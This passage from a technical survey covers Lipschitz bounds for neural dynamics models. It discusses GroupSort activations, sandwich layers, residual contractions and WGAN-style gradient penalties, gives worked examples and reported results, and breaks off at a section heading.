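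In flight, the network reduced the height error on landing from 0.13 metres to zero. When the drone flew an ellipse partly over a table, the error fell from 0.153 to 0.027 metres. Both comparisons are with a controller that has no network, so they show the benefit of learning the force, not of limiting the constant. There is less evidence for the benefit of limiting the constant. Shi and colleagues report that the controller without spectral normalisation could produce unexpected outputs that led to a crash, but they don't say how often. They also trained networks with and without normalisation on vertical speeds between −1 and 1 metres per second. At descents of up to 2 metres per second, the normalised network's predictions were much smoother.

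### When the product exceeds the true constant

A network's true constant can be far below the product of its layer norms. Gymnasium's pendulum keeps its angular velocity between −8 and 8, and a ReLU network with two hidden units can reproduce this cutoff exactly:

$$\mathrm{clip}(\omega)=\mathrm{ReLU}(\omega+8)-\mathrm{ReLU}(\omega-8)-8 .$$

A ReLU network with two hidden units can clip a number to a fixed range. The network's slope is 1 between the limits and 0 outside them, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its weight matrices are $(1,1)^{\mathsf T}$ and $(1,-1)$, each with norm $\sqrt2$, so the product of the norms is 2. This product overestimates the Lipschitz constant because the output layer responds most strongly when one hidden value rises and the other falls, and the hidden layer never produces such a change.

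The gap between the product of the norms and the Lipschitz constant grows with the number of bends. One example is a staircase function with 100 bends, whose slope alternates between 1 and 0. A network that represents it in the same way, with 100 hidden units, has two weight matrices, each with norm 10. The product of the norms is 100, but the Lipschitz constant is still 1.

If a designer limits the product of the two norms to 1, the network cannot learn this staircase. Each hidden unit changes the slope at one point, by its incoming weight times its outgoing weight. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sizes of these changes add up to at most the product of the norms. A ReLU network with one hidden layer therefore cannot reproduce the staircase with a slope above 0.01, or the velocity cutoff with a slope above 0.5, although the designer allows a Lipschitz constant of 1. Raising the limit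 restores the fit but weakens the guarantee, since a network that fits the staircase exactly has a certified constant of 100.

### MaxMin activations and norm-preserving layers

Adding layers reduces this loss of slope but does not remove it. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, prove this for single-output networks whose weight matrices all have spectral norms of at most 1. The result covers ReLU, tanh and any other activation that acts on one value at a time, never decreases and has Lipschitz constant 1. If such a network has slope 1 almost everywhere, it must be linear, so it cannot represent even the absolute value function.

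The proof follows the gradient backwards through the network. No layer can lengthen it, so a final length of 1 requires every layer to preserve its length. ReLU blocks the gradient at inactive units, so every unit the gradient reaches must be active. A ReLU network whose units are all active is linear.

Anil and colleagues replace ReLU with GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin and returns the larger value of each pair, then the smaller. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the gradient's length. The function is still nonlinear because the order depends on the input. MaxMin reproduces the pendulum's velocity cutoff exactly, using only weight matrices with a norm of 1. One layer keeps the larger of ω and −8, and the next keeps the smaller of that result and 8.

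Anil and colleagues measured the difference by training networks to estimate a Wasserstein distance whose true value was 1. The best network for this task computes a cone-shaped function with slope 1 in every direction, and a less expressive network gives a lower estimate. FullSort sorts all the values in a layer together.

| Activation | 128 inputs, 3 layers | 128 inputs, 7 layers | 512 inputs, 3 layers | 512 inputs, 7 layers |
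|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Few dynamics models need the maximum slope everywhere, so this test exaggerates the practical disadvantage. The gap was smaller when Anil and colleagues trained networks with a slope limit of 10 on a more ordinary task, recognising handwritten digits. The ReLU network's largest observed slope was about 8, while the GroupSort network's was much closer to 10. To reach even 8, the ReLU network kept more of its units active. In the worst case, about a tenth of them were always on and so added no nonlinearity.

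The weight matrices can also reduce the network's slope, because spectral normalisation fixes only the largest singular value and the others may be much smaller. Anil and colleagues therefore make all of them equal to 1, using an iteration due to Björck and Bowie. In its simplest form, it replaces $W$ with $W\big(I+\tfrac12(I-W^{\mathsf T}W)\big)$, which turns each singular value $s$ into $s(3-s^2)/2$. Over four rounds, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. They run two or three rounds per prediction during training and 15 or more at the end.

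Switching to MaxMin and switching to norm-preserving matrices each help, and combining them helps more. On another distance-estimation task, with images of digits, every estimate is a lower bound on the true distance, so higher is better. A ReLU network with spectral normalisation reached 0.95. MaxMin alone raised this to 1.36, norm-preserving matrices alone raised it to 1.40, and the two together raised it to 2.16.

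In theory, group size does not matter, because several MaxMin layers can together perform any sorting operation, as *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks* (2022) also notes. Anil and colleagues prove that GroupSort networks can approximate any single-output function within the Lipschitz bound, but their proof requires every weight matrix after the first to satisfy a maximum-norm constraint. They left the case of spectral-norm constraints open, though they found no function that networks with those constraints failed to fit.

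### Direct parameterisations

A different remedy is to stop limiting each matrix separately. ReLU has a property that the product of norms ignores. When a hidden unit's input changes by $d$, its output changes by some $q$ between 0 and $d$, so $q(d-q)\ge0$. In the velocity cutoff, both units receive the same change $d$, and the output changes by $q_1-q_2$. Rearranging the terms gives

$$d^2-(q_1-q_2)^2=(d-q_1-q_2)^2+2q_1(d-q_1)+2q_2(d-q_2)\ \ge\ 0 .$$

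The output therefore never changes by more than $d$, which proves a Lipschitz constant of 1, whereas the product gave 2. For larger networks, we can search for a similar proof by solving a semidefinite program, but this is slow. Keeping a network within such a bound during training used to require repeated projections or barrier terms, which became a bottleneck at around 1,000 neurons.

In *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, Wang and Manchester (2023) avoid both. They give formulas that turn any list of numbers into the weights of a network within the limit, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust the numbers freely and the network always satisfies the bound. They also prove that the formulas can produce every feedforward network that meets the semidefinite bound, including the ReLU network for the velocity cutoff with a limit of 1. The weakness of ReLU networks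 under tight limits therefore comes partly from limiting each matrix separately.

Their building block is the sandwich layer, which places the activation between two linked matrices:

$$h_{\text{out}}=\sqrt2\,A^{\mathsf T}\Psi\,\sigma\big(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}B\,h_{\text{in}}+b\big),\qquad AA^{\mathsf T}+BB^{\mathsf T}=I .$$

Here Ψ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, which training can choose freely. With a single unit, $A$ and $B$ are numbers with $A^2+B^2=1$. The layer's slope is then at most $2|AB|$, which is never more than $A^2+B^2=1$. A formula called the Cayley transform produces suitable pairs. For a single unit and any number $y$, it gives

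$$A=\frac{1-y^2}{1+y^2},\qquad B=\frac{-2y}{1+y^2} .$$

For example, $y=0.5$ gives $A=0.6$, $B=-0.8$ and a largest slope of 0.96. With many units, $y$ becomes a pair of unrestricted matrices, and the formula requires a matrix inverse. Stacking sandwich layers gives a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and multiplying both its input and its output by $\sqrt c$ changes this bound to $c$.

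### A test on three dynamical systems

Wei and colleagues built their system-identification networks from sandwich layers with 64 ReLU units each. They simulated a lightly damped linear system, a Van der Pol oscillator and a two-link robot arm. For the arm, the network learned only the effect of friction. Each dataset had 120,000 to 200,000 noisy readings.

They compared these networks with two alternatives of similar size. One was an ordinary network with weight decay, which penalises large weights. The other was a Lipschitz-regularised network, which adds a penalty on its Lipschitz constant as estimated from each batch of training data. They tried eight penalty strengths for each alternative, kept the best, and trained every network from four random starts. The table gives the average upper bound on the Lipschitz constant and the resulting bound on the error anywhere in the state space.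 They computed the error bound by dividing the state space into small cells and applying the nearest-recording bound in each.

| Network | Linear system | Oscillator | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.9; 2.36 | 5.3; 1.10 | 15.2; 4.11 |
| Lipschitz-regularised | 14.2; 1.85 | 17.2; 2.94 | 10.9; 3.00 |
| Sandwich layers | 2.0; 0.51 | 4.0; 0.90 | 2.6; 0.83 |

The difference in guarantees becomes enormous over time. If the error in the predicted rate of change is at most $a$ and the network's constant is γ, Wei and colleagues prove that simulated and true trajectories differ after time $t$ by at most

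$$\frac a\gamma\,\big(e^{\gamma t}-1\big).$$

For the linear system after one second, this is 1.6 with sandwich layers and about 20 million with ordinary networks. The figure for sandwich layers is still of limited use, because it grows to 14 after two seconds and the state space is a square with sides of only 6.

The constrained and ordinary networks had nearly equal test errors, although their guarantees differed much more. This is probably because the test compares predictions with rates calculated from noisy readings, so noise accounts for most of the error in both cases. The regularised networks lost more accuracy when data were scarce. With a quarter of the data for the linear system, their mean squared error was 0.0080, compared with 0.0054 for sandwich layers. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the penalty's estimate of the Lipschitz constant, which depends on the number of data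 points.

The study's constants for the two alternatives are upper bounds computed after training, so the true values may be lower. The error bounds also treat the calculated rates as exact and rely on estimates of the systems' own constants. Wei and colleagues did not try spectral normalisation, so their results don't show whether sandwich layers are worth the extra computation.

### Residual models

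To keep a residual model's Lipschitz constant within $c$, the designer limits the constant of its network $g$ to $c-1$. This rule can never certify a contraction, and it restricts rotation and contraction as much as expansion, although only expansion makes errors grow. Suppose a system rotates its state by 0.1 radians per step, which leaves all distances unchanged. The change in state has a Lipschitz constant of about 0.1, so an accurate residual model gets a certified constant of 1.1. Over 100 steps, the certified growth is about 14,000-fold, although the true system has none. With a limit of 1.01, the network can rotate the state by only about 0.01 radians per step, a tenth of the true speed.

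One remedy is to copy only part of the state. The model $\hat f(s,a)=0.5\,s+g(s,a)$, with the Lipschitz constant of $g$ limited to 0.4, has a certified constant of 0.9. But if the true system barely changes between steps, $g$ must learn to supply the other half of the state, which loses some of the advantage of the residual form.

Another remedy gives the added term a special structure. Wang and Manchester describe an earlier layer of this kind:

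$$z=x-\frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\,W\,\sigma\big(W^{\mathsf T}x+b\big).$$

The slope of σ lies between 0 and 1, so the subtracted term removes between zero and two times any small difference between two inputs, depending on the direction of that difference. The layer therefore multiplies differences by factors between −1 and 1, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Adding the constants of the two terms would give a looser bound of 3. Multiplying the layer's output by 0.9 makes it a certified contraction. Rotating the state takes two such layers in a row, because a rotation is made of two reflections.

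### Planning with a bounded world model

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) limits the Lipschitz constant to help its planner rather than to reduce compounding error. The planner replaces the world model with a linear approximation around a candidate plan, solves the resulting simpler problem for an improved plan, checks the improvement in the full model, and repeats up to 40 times. This works well only if the approximation stays accurate near the candidate plan, so the model's Jacobian must not change too fast.

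A Lipschitz limit bounds a function's slopes but does not prevent them from changing abruptly. For example, the Jacobian of MaxMin jumps when the two values in a pair, $a$ and $b$, change order. The larger value is $\tfrac12(a+b+|a-b|)$, and the smaller is the same expression with a minus sign before the absolute value. Younger replaces $|a-b|$ with $\sqrt{(a-b)^2+\delta^2}$, which rounds off the corner. The smoothed activation still has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its Jacobian changes at a rate of at most $\sqrt2/\delta$.

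Suppose a network has $n$ weight matrices with norms of at most $c_1,\dots,c_n$. Younger proves that its Jacobian has a Lipschitz constant β with

$$\beta\le\frac{\sqrt2}{\delta}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}c_i\Big)\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\prod_{j\le i}c_j ,$$

and that the linear approximation is wrong by at most $\tfrac12\beta\|\Delta\|^2$ at a distance $\|\Delta\|$. The sum has one term for each activation layer. A change in the input can grow on its way to that layer, which makes the layer's slope change faster.

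With three matrices, a total limit of 1.5 and δ = 0.05, each $c_i$ is 1.145 and the formula gives β ≤ 104. The approximation error is at most 0.52 at a distance of 0.1, and 0.0052 at a distance of 0.01. This bound on β applies to the networks that predict reward, future value and distance from danger. The dynamics model is residual, so its network has a limit of 0.5 instead of 1.5. Copying the state adds no curvature, and the same formula gives a bound of about 20. With a total limit of 1.2, the dynamics network's limit is 0.2 and its bound is about 5. These worst cases occur only when the two values in a pair are nearly equal.

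Younger tested the planner on two simulated tasks, PointGoal1 and PointGoal2, in which a small robot must reach a series of goals without touching hazards. The world models learned from about a million recorded transitions per task and represented the state with 32 numbers. For each task, Younger trained one model with a limit of 1.2, one with a limit of 1.5 and one with no limit, and ran 30 episodes at each of five safety margins. The planner started from a plan found by random sampling.

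The planner usually settled on a plan sooner with a limit. On PointGoal1, it reached the cap of 40 iterations on 2–29% of steps with a limit of 1.5, compared with 33–44% with no limit. On PointGoal2, it reached the cap on 13–22% of steps with that limit and 19–35% without one. Across both limits, both tasks and all margins, the planner reached the cap less often with the bounded model in 18 of 20 comparisons. Younger found no loss of return.

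There was no clear effect on safety. With a limit of 1.5, the planner's violation rate was 3.8 percentage points lower than that of a sampling planner with the same computing time. It was 1.7 points higher both with a limit of 1.2 and with no limit. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Younger cautions that, with only one trained model per setting, the effect of the limit cannot be separated from chance differences between training runs. The 20 comparisons share six models, so they are far from independent. Younger also did not compare the models' rollout errors, so the faster convergence shows that the bounded models were easier to plan with, but it does not show that they predicted better.

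## Gradient penalties and their maximum-margin derivation

A gradient penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows with the size of the network's derivative at chosen inputs. Unlike a limit on the weights, it acts only at those inputs, and it does not guarantee a bound even there, because training balances the penalty against the rest of the loss. The best-known gradient penalties come from GANs, where the discriminator has a single output, so its Jacobian is a single row, the gradient.

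### The Wasserstein GAN penalty

The discriminator of a Wasserstein GAN, or critic, gives each sample a score. Training looks for the critic $f$ that best separates the average scores of real and generated samples:

$$\max_{L(f)\le1}\ \mathbb E_{\text{real}}\,f(x)-\mathbb E_{\text{generated}}\,f(x).$$

This maximum equals the Wasserstein distance between the two kinds of sample, by the duality theorem used to derive the value bounds. Without a limit on $L(f)$, scaling up all the critic's scores could make the difference arbitrarily large.

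Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, replaced weight clipping with the penalty

$$\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\hat x}\big(\|\nabla f(\hat x)\|_2-1\big)^2 .$$

"Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs" chooses each point $\hat x$ at random on a straight line between a real and a generated sample, and sets the penalty weight λ to 10. The penalty pulls the gradient norm towards 1 from both sides, although the constraint only requires it to be at most 1. The justification comes from how the optimal critic behaves when generated samples are paired with real ones so that the average distance between them is as small as possible. The critic's score then rises by exactly the distance between the members of each pair. Since its slope never exceeds 1, the slope must equal 1 everywhere on the line between them.

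Gulrajani and colleagues trained 200 randomly chosen architectures on small images. They counted a run as a success if its Inception score, a measure of image quality and variety, passed a threshold. With a threshold of 5, 147 architectures succeeded only with the gradient-penalty method, 42 succeeded with both it and a standard GAN, and none succeeded only with the standard GAN. The two methods also differ in the rest of the loss, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the penalty.

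Training with a gradient penalty tends to produce a slope above the target of 1. *Banach Wasserstein GAN* (Adler and Lunz, 2018) shows that, for a generator that outputs only a blank image, the best slope is $1+\bar r/(2\lambda)$, where λ is the penalty weight and $\bar r$ is the average length of a real image as a vector. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, $\bar r$ is about 27, so λ = 10 gives a slope of 2.35. Even λ = 27, the value given by the paper's rule of thumb, gives 1.5.

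### Penalising only steep gradients

The two-sided penalty also punishes gradients below 1, which satisfy the constraint. Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnikov (2017), in *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs*, object that the argument for a slope of 1 covers only lines between paired samples, while training draws the real and the generated sample independently. The best critic can also have a kink. If the real data lie at 0 and the generated data at −1 and 1, it is $1-|x|$. A smooth network that approximates this function has a slope of zero at the top, and the two-sided penalty works against it there. Petzka and colleagues recommend the one-sided form

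$$\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\hat x}\big(\max(0,\ \|\nabla f(\hat x)\|_2-1)\big)^2 ,$$

which is zero until the norm exceeds 1. The critic does not need the upward pull, because maximising its objective already makes it use all the slope it can get.

The evidence from GANs is mixed on whether the one-sided or two-sided penalty works better. On CIFAR-10, Petzka and colleagues got higher Inception scores with the one-sided form at all five values of λ they tried, by 0.04 to 0.27. Gulrajani and colleagues compared the forms on 174 architectures and report that the two-sided form won 100 times and the one-sided form 77 times. These counts add up to 177 instead of 174, but the difference between 100 and 77 is not statistically significant anyway.

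The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided penalty is easier for a dynamics model, because fitting the data does not require the model to be equally steep everywhere. For the pendulum, a two-sided penalty with a target of 1.478, the system's Lipschitz constant, would push the model to overestimate the gentler stretching near horizontal.

Neither form controls the gradient between the sampled points. If a function on a line of length 1 rises by 0.5 over an interval of length 0.01, its slope there is 50, but a batch of 64 random points on the line misses that interval 53% of the time. For GANs, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2019) prove in *Towards Efficient and Unbiased Implementation of Lipschitz Continuity in GANs* that limiting the gradient on the lines between real and generated samples is enough for the best critic's gradients to point generated samples towards real ones.

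A dynamics model has no generated samples to interpolate toward, and its rollouts can leave the lines between recorded states. Recorded states alone cannot certify the region between trajectories, so *Adaptive Stability-Constrained Neural Differential Equations for Controlled Dynamical Systems with Unknown Inputs* (2026) evaluates its training constraints at a mixture of recorded states, rollout states and randomly shifted states nearby. This mixture makes the gaps between evaluated states smaller but does not eliminate them.

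### From margins to a gradient penalty

Gradient penalties also help GANs that don't use the Wasserstein distance, which the original argument does not explain. Jolicoeur-Martineau and Mitliagkas (2019), in *Gradient Penalty from a Maximum Margin Perspective*, derive them from classification instead. A classifier assigns $x$ to one class if $f(x)$ is positive and to the other if it is negative. Its decision boundary is the set of points where $f$ is zero. The margin of $x$ is the length of the shortest step that reaches the boundary:

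$$\gamma_p(x)=\min_r\|r\|_p\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x+r)=0 .$$

Here $p$ determines how we measure length. Setting $p=2$ gives Euclidean length, $p=1$ gives the sum of the absolute changes in the coordinates, and $p=\infty$ gives the largest absolute change.

This minimum has no formula for a general network, so Jolicoeur-Martineau and Mitliagkas replace $f$ near $x$ with its linear approximation $f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot r$. To reach the boundary, the step has to change this by $|f(x)|$. Hölder's inequality limits the change that a step can produce:

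$$|\nabla f(x)\cdot r|\le\|\nabla f(x)\|_q\,\|r\|_p,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1 .$$

Some direction achieves equality, so to first order the margin is

$$\gamma_p(x)\approx\frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_q}.$$

The norm in the denominator is the dual of the norm that measures the step. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, while the dual of $p=1$ is $q=\infty$ and the dual of $p=\infty$ is $q=1$. For $f(x)=3x_1+4x_2-10$, the score at the origin is −10 and the gradient is (3, 4). The origin's margin is 10/5 = 2 for the Euclidean norm, 10/4 = 2.5 for $p=1$, and 10/7 ≈ 1.43 for $p=\infty$. The formula is exact here because the function is linear.

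To make the classifier correct as well as confident, they replace $|f(x)|$ with $yf(x)$, where the label $y$ is 1 or −1. Training can't simply maximise the resulting ratio, because multiplying $f$ by ten multiplies the top and the bottom alike. A support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest margin, deals with this by requiring $yf(x)\ge1$ and minimising the gradient. In its basic form this works only if the classifier can separate the classes perfectly. Jolicoeur-Martineau and Mitliagkas limit the gradient and maximise the score:

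$$\max_f\ \mathbb E\,[\,y f(x)\,]\quad\text{such that}\quad\|\nabla f(x)\|_q\le1 .$$

If the gradient norm of $f$ is at most 1 everywhere, the score of a correctly classified point $x$ cannot fall to zero at any distance less than $|f(x)|$. The point's margin is therefore at least its score, so raising the average score raises the average guaranteed margin.

Replacing the constraint with a penalty and allowing other losses gives the general form

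$$\min_f\ \mathbb E\big[\ell(yf(x))+\lambda\,g(\|\nabla f(x)\|_q)\big].$$

This is the penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues when $\ell(z)=-z$, $g(z)=(z-1)^2$ and $q=2$. It is an unsquared one-sided penalty when $g(z)=\max(0,z-1)$. A linear $f$ with the hinge loss $\ell(z)=\max(0,1-z)$ and $g(z)=z^2-1$ gives the standard support vector machine for overlapping classes.

The method maximises an average margin, so individual margins can still be very small. Suppose the real data is at 0, the generated data is at −1 and 1, and the two classes have equal weight. The critics $1-|x|$ and $0.5-|x|$ then both have an average margin of 0.5. The first puts its boundary on the generated samples, which gives them a margin of zero, while the second gives every sample a margin of 0.5.

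Jolicoeur-Martineau and Mitliagkas measured the margins of a classifier trained to distinguish a spiral from a copy 1.5 times as large. The average margin was about 0.25 without a gradient penalty and between 0.31 and 0.85 with one, depending on the penalty and the distance measure. The two-sided penalty gave a larger margin than the one-sided penalty in all nine comparisons, although they favour the one-sided form on theoretical grounds.

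They argue that this helps GANs because the generator learns from the critic's slope at its own samples. Suppose the real data lie at 1, the generated data at −1, and the critic is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If its steepest slope is 1, its slope at the generated samples is 0.07. If its steepest slope is 2, the curve flattens out sooner and the slope at those samples is 0.003. Fitting a dynamics model involves no generator, so this benefit does not apply.

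### Which norm goes with which

The derivation connects to the Lipschitz constant through a result that Adler and Lunz prove. A differentiable function $f$ on the whole space is $K$-Lipschitz, with distance between inputs measured by the $p$-norm, if and only if

$$\|\nabla f(x)\|_q\le K\ \text{ for every }x,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1 .$$

Jolicoeur-Martineau and Mitliagkas state that, for $p$ above 2, a function is $K$-Lipschitz in the $p$-norm if and only if $\|\nabla f\|_p\le K$. The Lipschitz condition does imply the gradient bound, because for $p\ge2$ the $p$-norm of a vector is never larger than its dual norm, but the converse is false. For example, $f(x)=x_1+x_2$ has gradient (1, 1), whose largest entry is 1, but raising both inputs by 1 is a step of length 1 in the maximum norm and changes $f$ by 2. With $d$ inputs, the true constant can be $d$ times the stated one. Their proof bounds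 the dot product of two vectors by the product of their $p$-norms, which is valid only up to $p=2$. The error does not affect their penalties, because these use the dual norm.

### The L∞ penalty

The framework led Jolicoeur-Martineau and Mitliagkas to a penalty that GAN researchers had apparently not tried, $\max(0,\|\nabla f\|_\infty-1)$, which limits the largest entry of the gradient. By duality, it corresponds to margins measured with $p=1$. They expected these margins to be more robust, because methods that minimise the 1-norm are less sensitive to outliers. They tested the penalty on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of cats. The table gives the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). All four columns use the one-sided form, and HingeGAN is a GAN trained with the hinge loss.

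| Images and network | Wasserstein, L2 | Wasserstein, L∞ | HingeGAN, L2 | HingeGAN, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DCGAN | 37.8 | 36.0 | 33.9 | 27.1 |
| CIFAR-10, standard CNN | 31.8 | 74.3 | 27.3 | 21.3 |
| Cats 32×32, standard CNN | 21.4 | 66.5 | 23.9 | 24.0 |
| Cats 64×64, DCGAN | 43.7 | 18.3 | 29.6 | 17.5 |

With the hinge loss, the L∞ penalty did clearly better in three of four settings and tied in the other. With the Wasserstein loss, it did much worse on the standard CNN. Each figure comes from a single training run, so smaller differences may be due to chance. The reported advantage of one-sided penalties doesn't hold for the L2 norm, where the two-sided penalty had the lower distance in 9 of 12 comparisons in the final results.

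The L∞ penalty may have done well because it was the loosest, rather than because it produced better margins. The same target of 1 allows very different slopes in different norms. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, and if the gradient is spread evenly over them, an L∞ norm of 1 corresponds to a Euclidean norm of 55, while an L1 norm of 1 corresponds to 0.018. The L1 penalty, the tightest, did worst on CIFAR-10, with distances between 60 and 179. Separating the two explanations would require testing several targets for each norm.

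### What carries over to a dynamics model

A dynamics model predicts continuous quantities, such as angles and velocities, rather than classes, so it has no decision boundary and no margin to maximise. The reason to penalise its gradient is to limit the growth of error along a rollout. *Long-time predictive modeling of nonlinear dynamical systems using neural networks* (2018) gives this reason for penalising the Frobenius norm of a dynamics network's Jacobian, and distinguishes it from the usual aim of better generalisation.

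A penalty on the Jacobian's size alone can push training towards a trivial model that barely responds to its input, as *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (2026) warns. A one-sided penalty reduces this risk if its target is at least the system's own Lipschitz constant, because it then doesn't penalize an accurate model.

If a predicted quantity lies $m$ away from a threshold and the model's Lipschitz constant is $L$, the margin argument still implies that no input change smaller than $m/L$ can make the prediction cross the threshold. A change of size $d$ moves the prediction by at most $Ld$, which is less than $m$ when $d<m/L$.

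Suppose a model predicts that a robot will be 0.50 metres from an obstacle after its next step, and the planner rejects any action that brings it within 0.20 metres. The margin $m$ is then 0.30 metres. If the state is scaled so that all its coordinates are in metres and the prediction's Lipschitz constant is 1.5, a state error of less than 0.20 metres can't change the planner's decision. With a constant of 6, the limit falls to 0.05 metres. These limits apply to the Euclidean norm of the error across all coordinates. For example, four sensors that are each off by less than 0.1 metres stay within the 0.20 limit, but with sixteen sensors, each has to be off by less than 0.05 metres to stay within the same limit.

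This guarantee covers the predicted distance, but the robot's safety depends on the real distance. If the model's own error is at most 0.05 metres, subtracting that from $m$ first lowers the tolerable state error from 0.20 to 0.25/1.5 = 0.17. Over a rollout, the multi-step bound replaces the sensor error. If the one-step error is at most 0.01 and the dynamics model has a Lipschitz constant of 1.2, the predicted state is off by at most 0.26 after ten steps. The distance to a fixed obstacle changes by no more than the robot's position does, so a predicted clearance of 0.50 guarantees a real clearance of at least 0.24. After eleven steps the bound is 0.32, and the planner can no longer rule out a real distance below 0.20.

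The guarantee requires the constant $L$ to hold over the whole region the input might reach. The first-order margin uses only the gradient at one point, so it can be badly wrong. Suppose a laser rangefinder's beam just misses a pole and measures 3 metres to the wall behind it. If the predicted reading changes by only 0.1 metres per metre of sideways movement, the first-order margin to the 0.20-metre threshold is 28 metres, even though moving 5 centimetres could put the pole in the beam.

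### Penalising only the largest gradient

A maximum-margin penalty is easy to confuse with a penalty on the maximum gradient. The former averages over all the sampled points, and the word "maximum" refers to the margin. Even the L∞ version takes its maximum over the entries of one gradient and then averages over points. Zhou and colleagues penalise only the steepest point:

$$\lambda\Big(\max_{\hat x}\|\nabla f(\hat x)\|_2-1\Big)^2 .$$

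The table shows what four points in a batch contribute to each penalty, before averaging and with λ = 1.

| Gradient norm | Two-sided | One-sided | Largest only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3.0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Zhou and colleagues reason that only the steepest point determines the Lipschitz constant. A soft penalty leaves the constant above 1, and an averaged penalty also pushes down every other gradient between 1 and that constant, which distorts the critic for no benefit. In a test with two real and two generated points in a plane, the critic kept oscillating under the two-sided averaged penalty but settled on the best solution under the largest-gradient penalty. On the full CIFAR-10 data, the two penalties gave similar images. Zhou and colleagues think this is because training at that scale never gets close to the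 best critic.

The largest gradient in a batch underestimates the largest gradient overall. *Lipschitz Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019), which proposed the penalty earlier, suggests keeping the steepest points found so far and adding them to each new batch, though Zhou and colleagues found this usually unnecessary. For applications that need the Lipschitz constant to meet its target, they add a multiplier and adjust it until the largest sampled gradient equals 1.

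In principle this penalty suits a dynamics model well, because the rollout bound depends on the largest stretch. Contacts would be a problem, though. If one recording in a thousand contains an impact, 77% of batches of 256 contain none. In the rest, the impact is likely to be the steepest point, so the penalty would act only there. It would then penalize steepness that is part of the real dynamics and leave spurious steepness elsewhere uncorrected.

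No published dynamics model appears to have been trained with either the L∞ maximum-margin penalty or the largest-gradient penalty. The closest methods average over points. Ke and colleagues adapted the idea of Gulrajani and colleagues for the model that generates their corrective examples. They estimate the local slope by adding small random changes to a recorded state, and add a fixed amount to the loss if the slope exceeds a limit. As printed, this term would not guide gradient descent, because a fixed amount has zero derivative, but their appendix lists other candidate losses. Sonigra and Kumar penalise the average squared Frobenius norm with no threshold, so their penalty also acts on gentle slopes.

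*Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) applies the one-sided form to the Jacobian of a learned dynamics model, reducing the controller's reward where $\max(0,\|J\|_F-\tau)^2$ is large. The controller learns to avoid states and actions where the model's Jacobian norm exceeds $\tau$, but the penalty does not make the model itself less steep.

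## Training a dynamics model with a gradient penalty

A GAN critic has one output, so its penalty limits the length of a single gradient. A dynamics model has an output for every state variable, and the quantity that governs the growth of rollout error is the spectral norm of its Jacobian. The one-sided penalty then becomes

$$\lambda\;\frac1{|B|}\sum_{(\tilde s,\tilde a)\in B}\max\big(0,\ \|J(\tilde s,\tilde a)\|_2-L\big)^2 .$$

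Here $J$ is the Jacobian of the predicted next state with respect to the current state, with the action held fixed. $B$ is the set of points where the penalty acts, and $L$ is the limit, for which the system's own estimated constant is the natural starting value. Each training update has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of recorded transitions and compute the squared one-step error.
2. Choose the states and actions at which to measure the Jacobian.
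3. Estimate the Jacobian's spectral norm at each of these points.
4. Add the penalty to the squared error.
5. Update the weights by gradient descent, and change λ if the schedule calls for it.

If the model predicts a distribution, the program can fix the random draw and differentiate the resulting next state, which matches the definition of the Lipschitz constant for random dynamics.

### Spectral norm or Frobenius norm

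Suppose that at some state the model's Jacobian is

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1.0&0.1\\-0.3&0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

and the limit is $L=1.05$. The spectral norm is 1.083, so the worst small difference grows by about 8% in one step, and the squared excess is 0.001. The Frobenius norm is 1.382, which gives a squared excess of 0.11, about a hundred times as large.

The two penalties also change the model differently. The spectral penalty acts only on the direction that $J$ stretches most, and reducing the norm to 1.05 changes no entry of $J$ by more than 0.033. The Frobenius penalty pulls every entry towards zero, because the derivative of the Frobenius norm is proportional to $J$. To meet the limit, it would have to multiply the whole matrix by 0.76, even though the other singular value, 0.859, was already below 1.

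The Frobenius norm becomes less useful as a limit on growth as the number of state variables increases. Most systems barely move over a short time step, so an accurate model's Jacobian is close to the identity. In 12 dimensions the identity has a spectral norm of 1 but a Frobenius norm of $\sqrt{12}=3.46$. If a model met a Frobenius limit of 1.05 by shrinking all directions equally, the difference between two states would shrink to 30% of its original size after one step and 9% after two.

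Raising the limit to $\sqrt{12}\times1.05=3.64$ avoids this but allows real growth. If eleven directions keep their length, the twelfth can grow by 49% per step, or 55-fold in ten steps, without any penalty.

For residual models, the program should differentiate the whole prediction $s+g(s,a)$, not just the network $g$. In the example, the Jacobian of the change, $J-I$, has a spectral norm of 0.318. Adding 1 for the copied state bounds the norm of $J$ by 1.318, but the penalty can use the actual norm, 1.083. The penalty is zero for a model that only rotates the state, whereas a limit on the weights of $g$ would restrict the rotation. For a model that predicts a rate of change, the program should differentiate the full step, $s+\Delta t\,\hat F(s,a)$.

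### Estimating the norm during training

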